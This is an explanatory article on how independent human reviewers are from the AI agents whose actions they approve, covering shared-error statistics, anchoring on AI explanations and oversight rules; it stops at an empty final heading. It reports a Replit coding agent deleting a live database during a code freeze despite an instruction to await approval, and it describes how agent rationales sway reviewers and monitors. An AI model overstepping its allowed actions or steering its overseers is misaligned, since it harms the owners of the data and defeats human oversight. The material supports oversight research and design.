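# Independence of human reviewers from the AI systems they oversee

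## What human approval of AI actions relies on

Human approval is a common safeguard for AI systems that can take actions such as sending emails, moving money or changing files. An organisation that does not fully trust such a system can require a person to approve or reject each action before it takes effect. In this arrangement, called per-action approval, the person is the reviewer and the AI system is the overseen system.

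Human approval works as a safeguard only if the reviewer catches the system's mistakes. That depends on the reviewer's skill and time and, less obviously, on whether the reviewer tends to make the same mistakes or has reasons to let them pass.

### From proposal to execution

Suppose an online shop uses a coding agent, an AI system that writes software and runs commands on the company's computers. A developer asks it to remove duplicate customer records from the production database, the live database behind the shop's website. The agent reads the shop's code and documentation and writes a command that deletes every customer record whose email address also appears on an older record. The agent then tries the command on a test copy of the database, and the command runs without trouble.

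The agent cannot run the command on the live database by itself. Control software between the agent and the database holds the password. It lets the agent read data, but it stops any command that would change data and sends a request to a database engineer. She sees the command, a short explanation from the agent (4,112 duplicates, all tests passed) and buttons to approve or reject the request. If she rejects it, the database stays unchanged, and the agent receives her reason and may try again. If she approves it, the control software runs exactly the command she saw and logs her name, the time and the result.

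The command is flawed because some families share an email address, so some of the "duplicates" are real people with their own orders. The test copy happened to contain no such families. If the engineer doesn't catch the problem, the shop will learn about it from its customers.

All this assumes that the control software actually stops the command. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that a coding agent made by Replit had deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is allowed to change the software. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Jason Lemkin, the entrepreneur testing the agent, had told it not to proceed without human approval. The approval requirement was only an instruction, and the agent was still able to act without approval. Strict per-action approval removes that ability, but it guarantees only that a person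 gives an answer.

### The case for approval

Human approval is meant to compensate for the faults that developers cannot remove from an AI system. If a competent person can veto each action, the system and the reviewer only have to be reliable together. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, follows this reasoning. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, human oversight is aimed particularly at risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as deliberate monitoring and intervention, and judges its effectiveness by how far it makes harm less likely and less severe.

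Suppose, for example, that one in fifty of the agent's proposals has a flaw, and the engineer misses one flaw in ten. If her misses are unrelated to the agent's mistakes, one proposal in five hundred is both flawed and approved, a tenfold improvement on having no reviewer. Now suppose nearly all the agent's flaws are of the shared-email kind, which is also the kind she misses. She still catches nine in ten flaws on a general list, but she misses most of the agent's. The difference between the two cases is a covariance, a measure of how far two error rates rise and fall together.

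Approval can also do harm when it gives people false confidence. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that organisations may assume human operators will inevitably catch whatever goes wrong. A company that reasons this way might give its agent wider access because an engineer signs off on everything, and end up less safe than it would have been with narrow access and no reviewer. Gaube and colleagues similarly object that badly designed oversight can leave people responsible for harm they cannot prevent.

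The second judgement does not always have to come from a person. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that differently built AI models, programs that apply fixed rules, and mathematical proofs can all supply independent checks for the kinds of fault they cover. A rule in the shop's database against deleting any customer with an open order would have blocked much of the damage while the engineer was at lunch. Such a rule cannot settle whether two people at one address should count as one customer. In Ghanem's account, people still decide questions like this about what the system should do, remain accountable, and keep the power to halt the system.

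### What a reviewer needs besides independence

Independence is one of several qualities a reviewer can lack, and people often confuse them. In each row below, the reviewer of the shop's deletion command lacks only one of the required qualities.

| What is missing | The reviewer | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | A customer-service manager with plenty of time, the full request and a free hand, who cannot read database commands | He talks to families with shared addresses every week, but cannot tell that the command would delete them |
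| Attention | An expert engineer on her sixtieth request of the day | She would see the flaw if she read the command, and she reads only the first line |
| Information | The same engineer, well rested, whose screen shows only the agent's summary | The summary contains nothing she could object to |
| Authority | An engineer who finds the flaw, but whose rejection counts only as a comment | The project lead overrules her and the command runs |
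| Independence | An engineer who lacks none of the above, and who wrote the documentation from which the agent took the idea that one address means one customer | She reads the command carefully and concludes that it is correct |

In a well-known case of oversight without authority, the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the EDPS points out that the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. Operators who do have the authority to override a system may still hold back because they fear the consequences if its recommendation later proves right.

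The engineer in the last row is the hardest to help. More time or more information on her screen would not change her answer. She would catch a mistyped table name or a missing backup, so she would do well on ordinary skill tests. Even monthly tests might not show her employer that she misses this particular agent's mistakes.

Independence alone is of little use, though. A reviewer who approves every request without reading it is statistically independent of the agent, because he misses every flaw regardless of its source, but his review provides no protection.

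### Two meanings of independence

Reviewers can be independent of an AI system in two ways. They have error independence if they are no more likely to miss a flaw in cases where the system tends to make one than elsewhere. They have organisational independence if their pay, standing and workload do not depend on approving the system's actions.

Error independence is a property of a particular pairing of checker and system. Ghanem notes that the same checker may be independent of one system and correlated with another, so the engineer who wrote the misleading documentation might be an excellent reviewer for an agent that had never read it. Independence can also change from one decision to the next. According to Ghanem, a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of it.

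Either kind can exist without the other. If the shop paid an outside consultant a fixed monthly fee that didn't depend on what she approved, she would have almost complete organisational independence. But if she had learnt from the same textbooks that an email address identifies a customer, she would approve the flawed command as readily as the shop's own engineer did.

The opposite case is a junior engineer on the project team, whose bonus depends on finishing by Friday. He used to work on the support desk, knows about the families, and sees the flaw at once. He may reject the command, or he may tell himself that the backups will cover it. This kind of pressure affects how carefully a reviewer checks and how he responds to the flaws he finds, so it can let bad commands through even when he spots faults independently of the agent. A new reporting line would help the engineer but not the consultant,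 who needs a different source of knowledge about customers.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It is much older than current AI. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) traces it through settings such as aviation and reports that researchers often understand it as missing or misplaced attention, with interacting technical, psychological and social causes.

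A reviewer who leans on the machine's answer does well when that answer is right but tends to repeat the machine's mistakes, whereas a tired reviewer may miss anything. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) concludes that a decision is in effect automated if the person accepts the output mainly because a machine produced it.

The EDPS's example shows how hard automation bias is to establish. In 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, began using an algorithm called HART to sort people into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, and frequently followed the algorithm. Automation bias could explain this, but so could officers sensibly following a good algorithm. Distinguishing the two requires knowing how often officers followed the algorithm when it was wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier see the same obstacle in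 court, because for many decisions nobody can say with confidence what the unbiased answer would have been.

### What the rules ask of reviewers

Article 14 covers "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category that includes certain uses in fields such as education and asylum, as well as safety components of regulated products. The shop's coding agent would probably fall outside it. Providers, the companies that develop such systems, must supply them in a form that lets overseers understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They object that the duty to enable this awareness falls on the provider, although the bias arises in the workplace of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Article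 26(2) separately requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence.

Article 14 does not require overseers to be independent, in either sense. It comes closest in its rule on remote biometric identification, the recognition of people at a distance by features such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it. This rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where the law treats it as disproportionate.

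None of this applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date, only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

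*Human review*, part of the audit toolkit from the UK's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, calls for reviewers with the knowledge, experience, authority and independence to challenge decisions. Under the guidance, organisations should give reviewers a manageable caseload, write their reporting lines into job descriptions, and log each override and the reasons for it. Most of these measures concern organisational independence, so a reviewer could satisfy all of them and still miss the same errors as the system.

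Engineers have worked on the problem for longer. IEEE 1012, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, deals with checking that software and other systems match their specification and serve their purpose. IEEE (2025) published the current edition in August 2025. The standard divides a checking team's independence into technical, managerial and financial parts, which the National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) explains clearly:

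- Technical independence means that the checkers had no part in development, form their own understanding of the problem, and use their own tools. Where they must share a tool with the developers, they should test it separately, in case it hides errors from both.
- Managerial independence means that the checkers answer to a different organisation and choose for themselves what to examine, how and when.
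- Financial independence means that someone outside the development organisation controls the checkers' budget.

A team can have one kind of independence without another. When the Council examined the Shuttle programme, the safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center reported to the centre's director and so was managerially independent, but part of its money came from the programme it was checking. NASA's *Software Independent Verification and Validation* now requires all three kinds for the agency's most critical projects, including human spaceflight. Auditors of company accounts work under comparable rules. However, the US Air Force told the Council that the further its checkers were from the developers' daily work, the longer their findings took to arrive. Such delays would be a serious problem for an engineer who must answer an agent's request within minutes.

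The technical part comes closest to error independence. In an annex to an earlier edition, IEEE (2005) warned that in-house checkers may overlook an error because they share the assumptions that hid it from the developers. The standard therefore calls for separate people with separate tools. Ghanem argues that this is no longer enough, because two firms can be independent on all three counts and still license the same AI model. They would then meet the standard but share the model's blind spots, so Ghanem would measure independence on the errors themselves. He notes that his broader claim, that AI systems built from the same material fail together when they write, defend and test software, is still a hypothesis.

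The shop's engineer could lose her independence in four ways. She might read the agent's explanation and remember its clean record before she has judged the command herself. She might check the command with a second AI tool that has the same faults as the agent. Even without a tool, she might miss the same problems as the agent because she learnt the same rules of thumb. Or her employer might make her lose time, credit or money whenever she rejects a command, until she approves one she knows is wrong.

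## How shared errors reduce the value of a second check

People often estimate what a second check adds by multiplying two error rates. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026), a paper on combining human and AI judgement of hazards, tabulates such products. If a person overlooks 20% of hazards and an AI system overlooks 40%, the estimate is that both overlook 8%. The same calculation gave one escaped flaw in five hundred for the shop's agent and engineer, assuming her misses were unrelated to its mistakes.

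The paper predicts large gains when the two sets of errors are "weakly correlated", but the products in its table don't account for any correlation.

### The covariance term

Suppose x is a single task for the overseen system, including everything that makes it easy or difficult. The system's proposal for x has a flaw with probability b(x), and if there is a flaw, the reviewer misses it with probability t(x). If nothing besides x links the error and the miss, the probability that a flaw gets through is b(x) × t(x).

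An organisation faces many cases, some far more often than others. Its escape rate, the share of all proposals that are flawed and still get approved, is the average of that product over the whole workload. With E[ ] standing for such an average:

escape rate = E[b × t]

The simple estimate is E[b] × E[t], which averages each rate first and multiplies afterwards. The gap between the two is, by definition, the covariance of b and t, so:

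escape rate = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

To calculate the covariance, we multiply b's difference from its average by t's difference from its average for each case, then average the products. Cases where both rates are unusually high or both are unusually low increase the covariance, while cases where one is high and the other is low reduce it.

Suppose the shop's agent makes 1,000 proposals, of which 100 are hard, perhaps because they depend on who counts as a separate customer. These numbers are invented:

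| Kind of case | Proposals | Flawed proposals | Share of flaws the engineer misses | Flaws that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 900 | 18 (2%) | 10% | 1.8 |
| Hard | 100 | 30 (30%) | 80% | 24 |
| All | 1,000 | 48 (4.8%) | 17%, averaged over all proposals | 25.8 |

The engineer would miss 17% of flaws if the flaws were spread evenly over all the proposals. Multiplying the agent's 4.8% flaw rate by 17% gives about 0.8%, or 8 escaped flaws. About 26 actually escape, and the covariance accounts for the other 18. Nearly all of the covariance comes from the hard cases, where the agent's flaw rate is 25 percentage points above its average and the engineer's miss rate is 63 points above hers.

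A manager who relied on the multiplication would believe that the engineer stops 83% of the agent's flaws, when she actually stops 46%. The manager might also try to improve her reviews of ordinary cases, but even perfect reviews there would stop fewer than two more flaws per thousand proposals, whereas halving her miss rate on hard cases would stop twelve more.

### The coincident-failure ratio

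Ghanem measures the problem with the coincident-failure ratio, which is the actual escape rate divided by the rate expected if system and reviewer erred independently. In the example it is 25.8 divided by 8.16, or about 3.2. A ratio of 1 indicates independence. A ratio above 1 means the system and reviewer tend to fail together, and a ratio below 1 means the reviewer is especially good at catching the system's errors.

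The system's flaw rate appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels out. This leaves the reviewer's miss rate on the system's flaws divided by her miss rate on flaws from elsewhere. The engineer misses 54% of the agent's flaws and would miss 17% of flaws spread evenly over the work, so the ratio is again 3.2.

The flaws from elsewhere have to be seeded faults, which are harmless flaws that somebody plants on purpose to test whether the reviewer catches them. If the shop measured the engineer's general miss rate on the agent's own flaws, it would divide 54% by 54%, and every reviewer would score 1.

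The result also depends on where the shop plants the faults. If it planted them only in ordinary cases, the engineer would miss 10% of them and her ratio would rise to 5.4, although neither she nor the agent had changed. Ghanem therefore says the measure is only as good as its test cases. He also recommends a separate ratio for each class of flaw, because a reviewer may be independent of a system on one class and correlated with it on another.

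### Careless reviewers can score well

A reviewer who approves every request unread has a ratio of exactly 1, and so would an engineer who decided by tossing a coin. The coin-tossing engineer would let through 24 of the agent's 48 flaws, slightly fewer than the conscientious engineer's 26, but would also reject 476 sound proposals.

Carelessness also limits how high a reviewer's ratio can go, because nobody can miss more than 100% of the agent's flaws. A reviewer who misses half of the seeded faults cannot score above 2, while the engineer, who misses 17%, could score almost 6. If she stopped paying attention to ordinary cases and missed 80% of both the seeded faults and the agent's flaws, her ratio would improve from 3.2 to 1, but the number of escaped flaws would rise from 26 to 38. An employer who rewarded reviewers only for a low ratio would encourage this. The ratio is useful only alongside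 the escape rate and a count of sound proposals rejected.

### Hard cases and influence can look the same

In the example, the engineer and the agent struggled with the same hundred cases, and the agent never influenced her. Suppose instead that she would have caught most of those flaws by herself, but missed 80% of them because the agent's explanations persuaded her. The counts and the ratio would be the same, but she would now benefit from not seeing the explanations until she had judged the command. Hiding them would not help an engineer who does not understand the hard cases.

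Human reviewers and AI systems have trouble with the same cases often enough that nobody can rule this out in advance. According to *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), a paper on errors shared by clinicians and language models, the lesions that radiologists find difficult in breast screening are also difficult for AI.

*Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) reports on a computer aid that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Twenty film readers used the aid on 60 cases, 30 of which were cancers. The aid had failed to mark 20 of these cancers correctly. The readers recalled only 52% of the cancers for further tests, and did particularly badly on the ones the aid had left unmarked. The aid might have misled them, or these cancers might have been nearly invisible to anyone. Separating the two explanations requires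 reviewers who judge the same cases without seeing the AI's output, so the researchers then made that comparison.

The team then gave the same films, without the marks, to 19 other readers. The unaided readers found significantly more of the cancers, and their advantage was greatest where the aid had failed. Since both groups read the same films, difficulty alone cannot explain the gap. The researchers planned the second study only after seeing the first, so they could not assign readers to the two groups at random. However, 12 of the 20 aided readers were radiologists, the most qualified type of reader, compared with 6 of the 19 unaided readers, which should if anything have favoured the aided group.

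### Programs written separately that failed together

The mathematics comes from engineers who wanted to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program. In this method, called N-version programming, a computer runs all the versions on each input and takes the majority answer. Its supporters borrowed an assumption from hardware, where spare parts wear out at different times, and expected separately written programs to fail at different times too.

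Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that this does not follow even if the teams never communicate. They imagined a large population of programmers and asked what proportion would write a program that fails on a given input. Call that proportion θ(x), the difficulty of input x. Two programs picked at random from this population both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance of a joint failure is:

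E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. It equals the covariance between two checkers' difficulties when both find exactly the same inputs hard.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrated the point with two similar coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. The two conditions are equally likely, and the same one always applies to both coins. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time, rather than the 25% expected if they were independent. Neither coin affects the other, but a tail on the first makes it more likely that the 60% condition applies, just as one program's failure makes it more likely that the input is difficult.

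The effect can be far larger when failures are rare. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) describe a hypothetical program that receives five kinds of input, one of which makes up 99% of its work and never causes a failure. A randomly chosen version of the program fails 0.58% of the time. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together about 3 times in 100,000. They actually fail together 370 times in 100,000, because all the failures occur in the remaining 1% of the work. An AI system that is nearly always right may show the same pattern, with its few errors concentrated in the cases that the reviewer also gets wrong.

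Knight and Leveson tested the assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Each of 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.

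Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million further tests and compared its answers with those of a heavily tested reference version. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, shared failures would have occurred on only about 126 tests.

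Knight and Leveson attributed some of the shared mistakes to gaps in the students' understanding of numerical analysis and geometry, not to the specification. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in pure mathematics but goes wrong in borderline cases on a computer that rounds its numbers. More than one student, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero.

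The programs were short, at most about a thousand lines, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not carry over to other applications. It did carry over to AI agents when Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave them the same task in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They counted 429 joint failures, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

A second version can still be useful when it shares errors with the first. Littlewood and colleagues report in their review that when Knight and Leveson combined their programs in threes and took the majority answer, the average trio was about ten times as reliable as the average single program. Some trios, though, were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so an organisation with one agent and one engineer cannot assume that its pair resembles the average.

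### Doing better than independence

Eckhardt and Lee's result is discouraging because their model gives both programs the same difficulty function. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) allows for teams that use different methods and so find different inputs hard. This replaces the variance in difficulty with the covariance between the two teams' difficulties, which can be negative. If each method is strong where the other is weak, the two programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

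The shop could benefit in the same way. Suppose a colleague who once worked on the support desk misses only 8% of flaws in hard cases but 18% in ordinary ones, because he is less fluent in database commands. Averaged over the workload, he misses 17%, the same as the engineer, so the two would be expected to score the same on a test with evenly spread seeded faults. If he reviewed the agent's proposals in her place, 5 to 6 flaws would escape instead of 26, a ratio of about 0.7.

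The difference is just as large if the shop keeps the engineer and adds a second reviewer who works separately from her. A second engineer with the same strengths and weaknesses would reduce the escaped flaws from 26 to 19, while the former support worker would reduce them to about 2.

In practice, two kinds of check sometimes complement each other, with each catching faults that the other often misses. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) uses an experiment with two simulated railway-signalling programs, each containing eight planted faults. Twenty-seven students looked for the faults by reading the code, and 36 others tested the programs by running them. In the second program, the code readers missed one fault 15% of the time, while the testers missed it 94% of the time. The readers missed another fault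 81% of the time, and the testers missed it 28% of the time.

The researchers used these miss rates to calculate what share of the faults would remain after two checks. In the second program, reading the code twice would leave 25.3% and testing it twice would leave 32.9%, but one reading and one test would leave only 17.9%. If the two methods had missed faults independently, the combination would have left 21.7%. In the first program, the covariance was slightly positive, and the combination would leave 19.9% instead of the 19.4% expected under independence, which was still less than either method would leave if used twice. A second check can be worth having even when its errors overlap a little with those of the first. Each program had only eight faults, so the exact percentages matter less than the ranking, which was the same in both.

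A second method that differs from the first may help less than a more similar one if it is much worse overall. A reviewer who knew everything about families with shared addresses and nothing about databases would have different blind spots from the agent's, but so many that more flaws might escape than with the engineer. In their 2001 review, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini also saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application before measuring it.

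### Why separate teams and vendors are not enough

Organisations usually separate people or suppliers so that they will make different errors. Distance did not achieve this in Knight and Leveson's experiment. In the preliminary analysis, every fault that occurred in more than one program occurred at both universities. The student with the most experience of this kind of software, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, also made several of the same mistakes as others. Separation stops people from copying each other's errors, but it does not stop them from making the same error independently because they learnt the same geometry or because the same shortcut is tempting.

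Separation can also prevent useful conversations within an organisation. Airbus used separately developed software versions for the flight controls of its A320, A330 and A340 aircraft. Boeing decided against this for its 777, reasoning that keeping the teams apart would restrict contact between its software and system engineers, which was an important protection against mistakes in the requirements.

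Adding more reviewers of the same kind does not solve the problem either. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) applies a model from reliability engineering to AI systems that audit other AI systems. Suppose each auditor misses 10% of flaws, and a component they share, such as the underlying model, makes them all miss the same 2%. At least 2% of flaws will then get past all of them, however many auditors the organisation adds. Two auditors with unrelated errors would together miss 1%. The paper acknowledges that the model only assumes auditors with no shared component are fully independent, since they may still miss the same hard cases.

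Buying two products from different vendors is weak evidence that their important components differ. Ghanem points out that vendors train their models on overlapping public text and code, sometimes build on the same base model, and test the results on the same benchmarks, which helps explain why models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Once installed, two products may also consult the same documents. If the shop's written rules define a customer by email address, any checker that applies those rules will approve the deletion command, whichever company made it.

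## How the AI's answer and its past record sway the reviewer

A reviewer who would catch an agent's mistakes if she worked alone may miss them once she has seen its answer or its past record. The answer can influence her judgement of the current request, and after a long run of sound proposals she may think the next one hardly needs checking. The mammography comparison was an early sign of the first problem, since readers who saw the computer's marks found fewer cancers than readers who did not.

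### Reading the answer first

Anchoring is people's tendency to stay close to the first answer they see, especially if it is plausible. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), anchoring makes people who supervise agents more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before reaching their own. If someone had asked the shop's engineer how to recognise a duplicate customer, she might have thought of names, birth dates and order histories. Once she has read a command that matches customers by email address, she only considers whether email addresses are good enough.

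She may then look for evidence that fits the AI's answer. Suppose she opens five of the 4,112 pairs of records and finds the same email address, surname and street in each. She may take this as confirmation that they are duplicates, but records of two people in the same family would match in the same way. To tell duplicates from families, she would have to compare other details, such as first names, and she has little reason to do so unless she already suspects a problem.

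Agreeing also saves work. The engineer can approve with one click, but to reject the command she has to find out what is wrong with it and write down a reason.

Per-action approval cannot completely remove this influence, because the reviewer has to see a command to approve it. But the reviewer can judge the command before reading the agent's explanation and its assurance that all tests passed, which is the idea behind judge-first procedures.

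Seeing an AI's answer makes people less willing to admit that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) describes five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked difficult questions. Participants could always decline to answer, and the researchers designed the questions so that the AI's advice was wrong. With the advice available, "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3% and accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, according to *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026). Participants' confidence nearly doubled. The effect appeared whether people asked for the advice or were shown it without asking.

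For the engineer, saying "I don't know" would mean holding the request until she had spoken to someone who knows the customers. The AI's advice in these experiments was always wrong, so the results show how people behave once the AI has made a mistake, which is when a reviewer matters. They cannot show whether AI advice helps or harms people overall.

### How influenced reviewers inflate a model's score

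Reviewers who see a machine's answers before giving their own can also distort the record of how good the machine is. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) demonstrated this in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, a preregistered experiment (they recorded their hypotheses before collecting the data). They hired 410 online workers to label excerpts from group conversations. The main set had 200 excerpts from New York conversations about health and vaccines, held during the COVID-19 pandemic, and 20 labels, such as "Family & Friends" and "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

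One group worked without help, and three others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. The first of these three saw a plain list, the second a list that named AI as the source, and the third a form with the suggested labels already highlighted.

When people labelled the excerpts without help, the majority chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had suggested. In the groups that saw those suggestions, the majority chose between 81% and 87% of them. Telling people that the labels came from an AI evidently did little to protect their judgement. When the suggestions came from Llama 3.1, a Meta model, the majority chose 65% of them.

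The annotators had not simply stopped paying attention. Those who saw suggestions did no worse on questions testing their understanding of the task. Excerpts took them 66 to 79 seconds each with GPT-4's suggestions and 54 seconds without, although some of the additional time probably went on an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. Annotators who saw suggestions also felt more confident in their answers.

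Schroeder and colleagues then graded the models using the majority's labels as an answer key. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the correct labels and adds few wrong ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the key from people who had worked alone, and 0.79 against the key from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. The models' labels were identical in both gradings, and the scores rose because annotators who had seen suggestions chose labels closer to the models' own. On a label about trust in community organisations, GPT-4's score rose from 0.28 to 0.82.

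The suggestions would also have changed a researcher's conclusions about New Yorkers. People who worked alone found only 4 excerpts in which a speaker based vaccination decisions on data, making this the rarest personal motive in the study. People who saw GPT-4's list found 19, which tied it for second most common.

The shop would make the same mistake if it estimated the agent's flaw rate by counting the engineer's rejections. The more the agent's explanations swayed her, the fewer flaws she would report, and the more reliable the agent would appear. A second engineer who read the same explanations would tend to agree with the first, and a manager might take their agreement as confirmation.

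The experiment does not show that the suggestions made the labels worse. The task was subjective, and annotators often disagreed even without AI, so GPT-4 may sometimes have identified a theme that people overlooked. Schroeder and colleagues add that online workers may be easier to sway than specialists or people who know the community.

### When the AI is right and when it is wrong

Following an AI's answer does harm only when the answer is wrong, so studies need separate figures for when the AI is right and when it is wrong. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) report both in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, a study of whether people and AI can do better together than either does alone. They selected questions on which GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, had reported low confidence. The questions ranged from reading comprehension and science to judging whether an AI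 assistant was behaving suspiciously. Some participants answered without seeing the model's output, while others first saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation.

The table shows accuracy on the 122 questions that the researchers kept for testing. "Right" and "wrong" refer to the model's main answer.

| | AI right (46 questions) | AI wrong (76 questions) | All 122 questions |
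|---|---|---|---|
| The AI alone | 100% | 0% | 37.7% |
| People who had not seen the AI's answers | 43.5% | 19.3% | 28.4% |
| People who had seen the AI's two answers | 60.9% | 24.6% | 38.3% |

Seeing the AI's answers raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points where the AI was right and by 5 points where it was wrong, though the 5-point rise could be due to chance. Participants adopted 77% of the AI's correct suggestions and 61% of its wrong ones. As a group, they were barely more accurate than the AI, mainly because they had adopted its correct answers.

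People who had seen the AI's answers were more accurate but slightly less independent of the AI. Those who had not seen the answers were wrong on 81% of the questions that the AI got wrong and 72% of all questions, which gives a coincident-failure ratio of 1.13. For those who had seen them, the figures were 75% and 62%, and the ratio was 1.22. The increase in the ratio is small and could be due to chance.

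Xu and colleagues regard the uneven gains as a sign of over-reliance, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. A significant gain in one group and a non-significant gain in another do not prove that the gains differ, and their plausible ranges overlap (6 to 29 points for the first and −2 to 13 points for the second). The suggestions also did not make people less accurate on questions where the AI was wrong, whereas the advice in the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues did. Two likely reasons are that these questions were so difficult that people had little accuracy to lose, and that the second suggestion was sometimes correct when the first was not.

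After reading through individual questions, the researchers concluded that the effect of a suggestion depended largely on how much effort it took to check. Suggestions helped when they directed people to the right part of a long story, where readers could quickly confirm the answer. They did harm in tedious tasks, such as evaluating a deeply nested logical expression. A careful person could solve these alone, but could avoid the work by accepting the answer on the screen. Comparing thousands of customer records to see which ones belong to families is similarly tedious.

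### What a written rationale adds

Explanations might help reviewers judge more independently by letting them check the AI's reasons for errors. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*. Their 228 evaluators screened 48 real entries to a global health competition held by MIT Solve, a programme that supports social ventures. Evaluators worked without AI, with only a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, or with a recommendation and a written rationale.

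Across 3,002 decisions, evaluators who saw an AI's recommendation were 19% more likely to decide as it recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. Adding rationales increased compliance further but did not lead to better decisions than the recommendations alone.

In *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, Lane and colleagues report that the extra compliance arose only on subjective criteria. On those, evaluators followed recommendations that came with a rationale 12 percentage points more often than recommendations without one. Rationales made no difference on objective criteria, which evaluators could check against facts. The 72 evaluators with ties to MIT Solve, whom the researchers counted as experts, behaved like the other 156.

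This pattern suggests that a rationale persuades people most when they cannot easily check it. The shop's engineer can check that the tests passed by rerunning them. But if the agent writes that the deleted records are redundant, she has to use her judgement, and fluent wording may sway her. The rationale is also poor evidence of how the model reached its recommendation, because a language model generates both as plausible text. If the agent wrongly assumes that one address means one customer, its explanation will probably repeat the assumption.

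The results on quality changed between versions of the paper. In the 2025 conference version, evaluators with either kind of AI help outperformed those without AI. Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that in the newest version, only the bare recommendations improved decisions, and rationales led evaluators to reject more ideas that an independent expert panel would have advanced. The researchers had planned for around 400 participants, according to an entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists register experiments, so the experiment may have been too small to settle the matter. In both versions, rationales raised compliance but did not improve decisions more than bare recommendations did.

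*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) describes a large experiment in which written explanations somewhat increased people's reliance on AI predictions but had no substantial effect on accuracy, however persuasive the text. In a *Nature Medicine* study reported by Digital Health Insights (2026), family doctors and laypeople assessed images of skin lesions, and explanations sometimes did more harm than good.

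None of these studies directly tested how reviewers respond to an agent's request for approval. In the MIT Solve experiment, compliance rose mainly when the AI recommended rejection, whereas an agent requesting approval always gives a reason to go ahead. A rationale can also help a sceptical reviewer. Evaluators who clicked more on the AI's objective reasons for rejecting an entry overrode the AI more often, particularly when they had a rationale. They may have been more sceptical to begin with, but they may also have used the rationale as a list of claims to check.

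Even an automated reviewer can do worse when it receives the agent's account of its own actions. Anthropic uses a second model to approve actions by its coding agent, Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's commentary. When the developers added the commentary and the output of the agent's tools, the model performed worse on a test set of actions that went beyond what users had authorised.

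### How a good record turns approval into a habit

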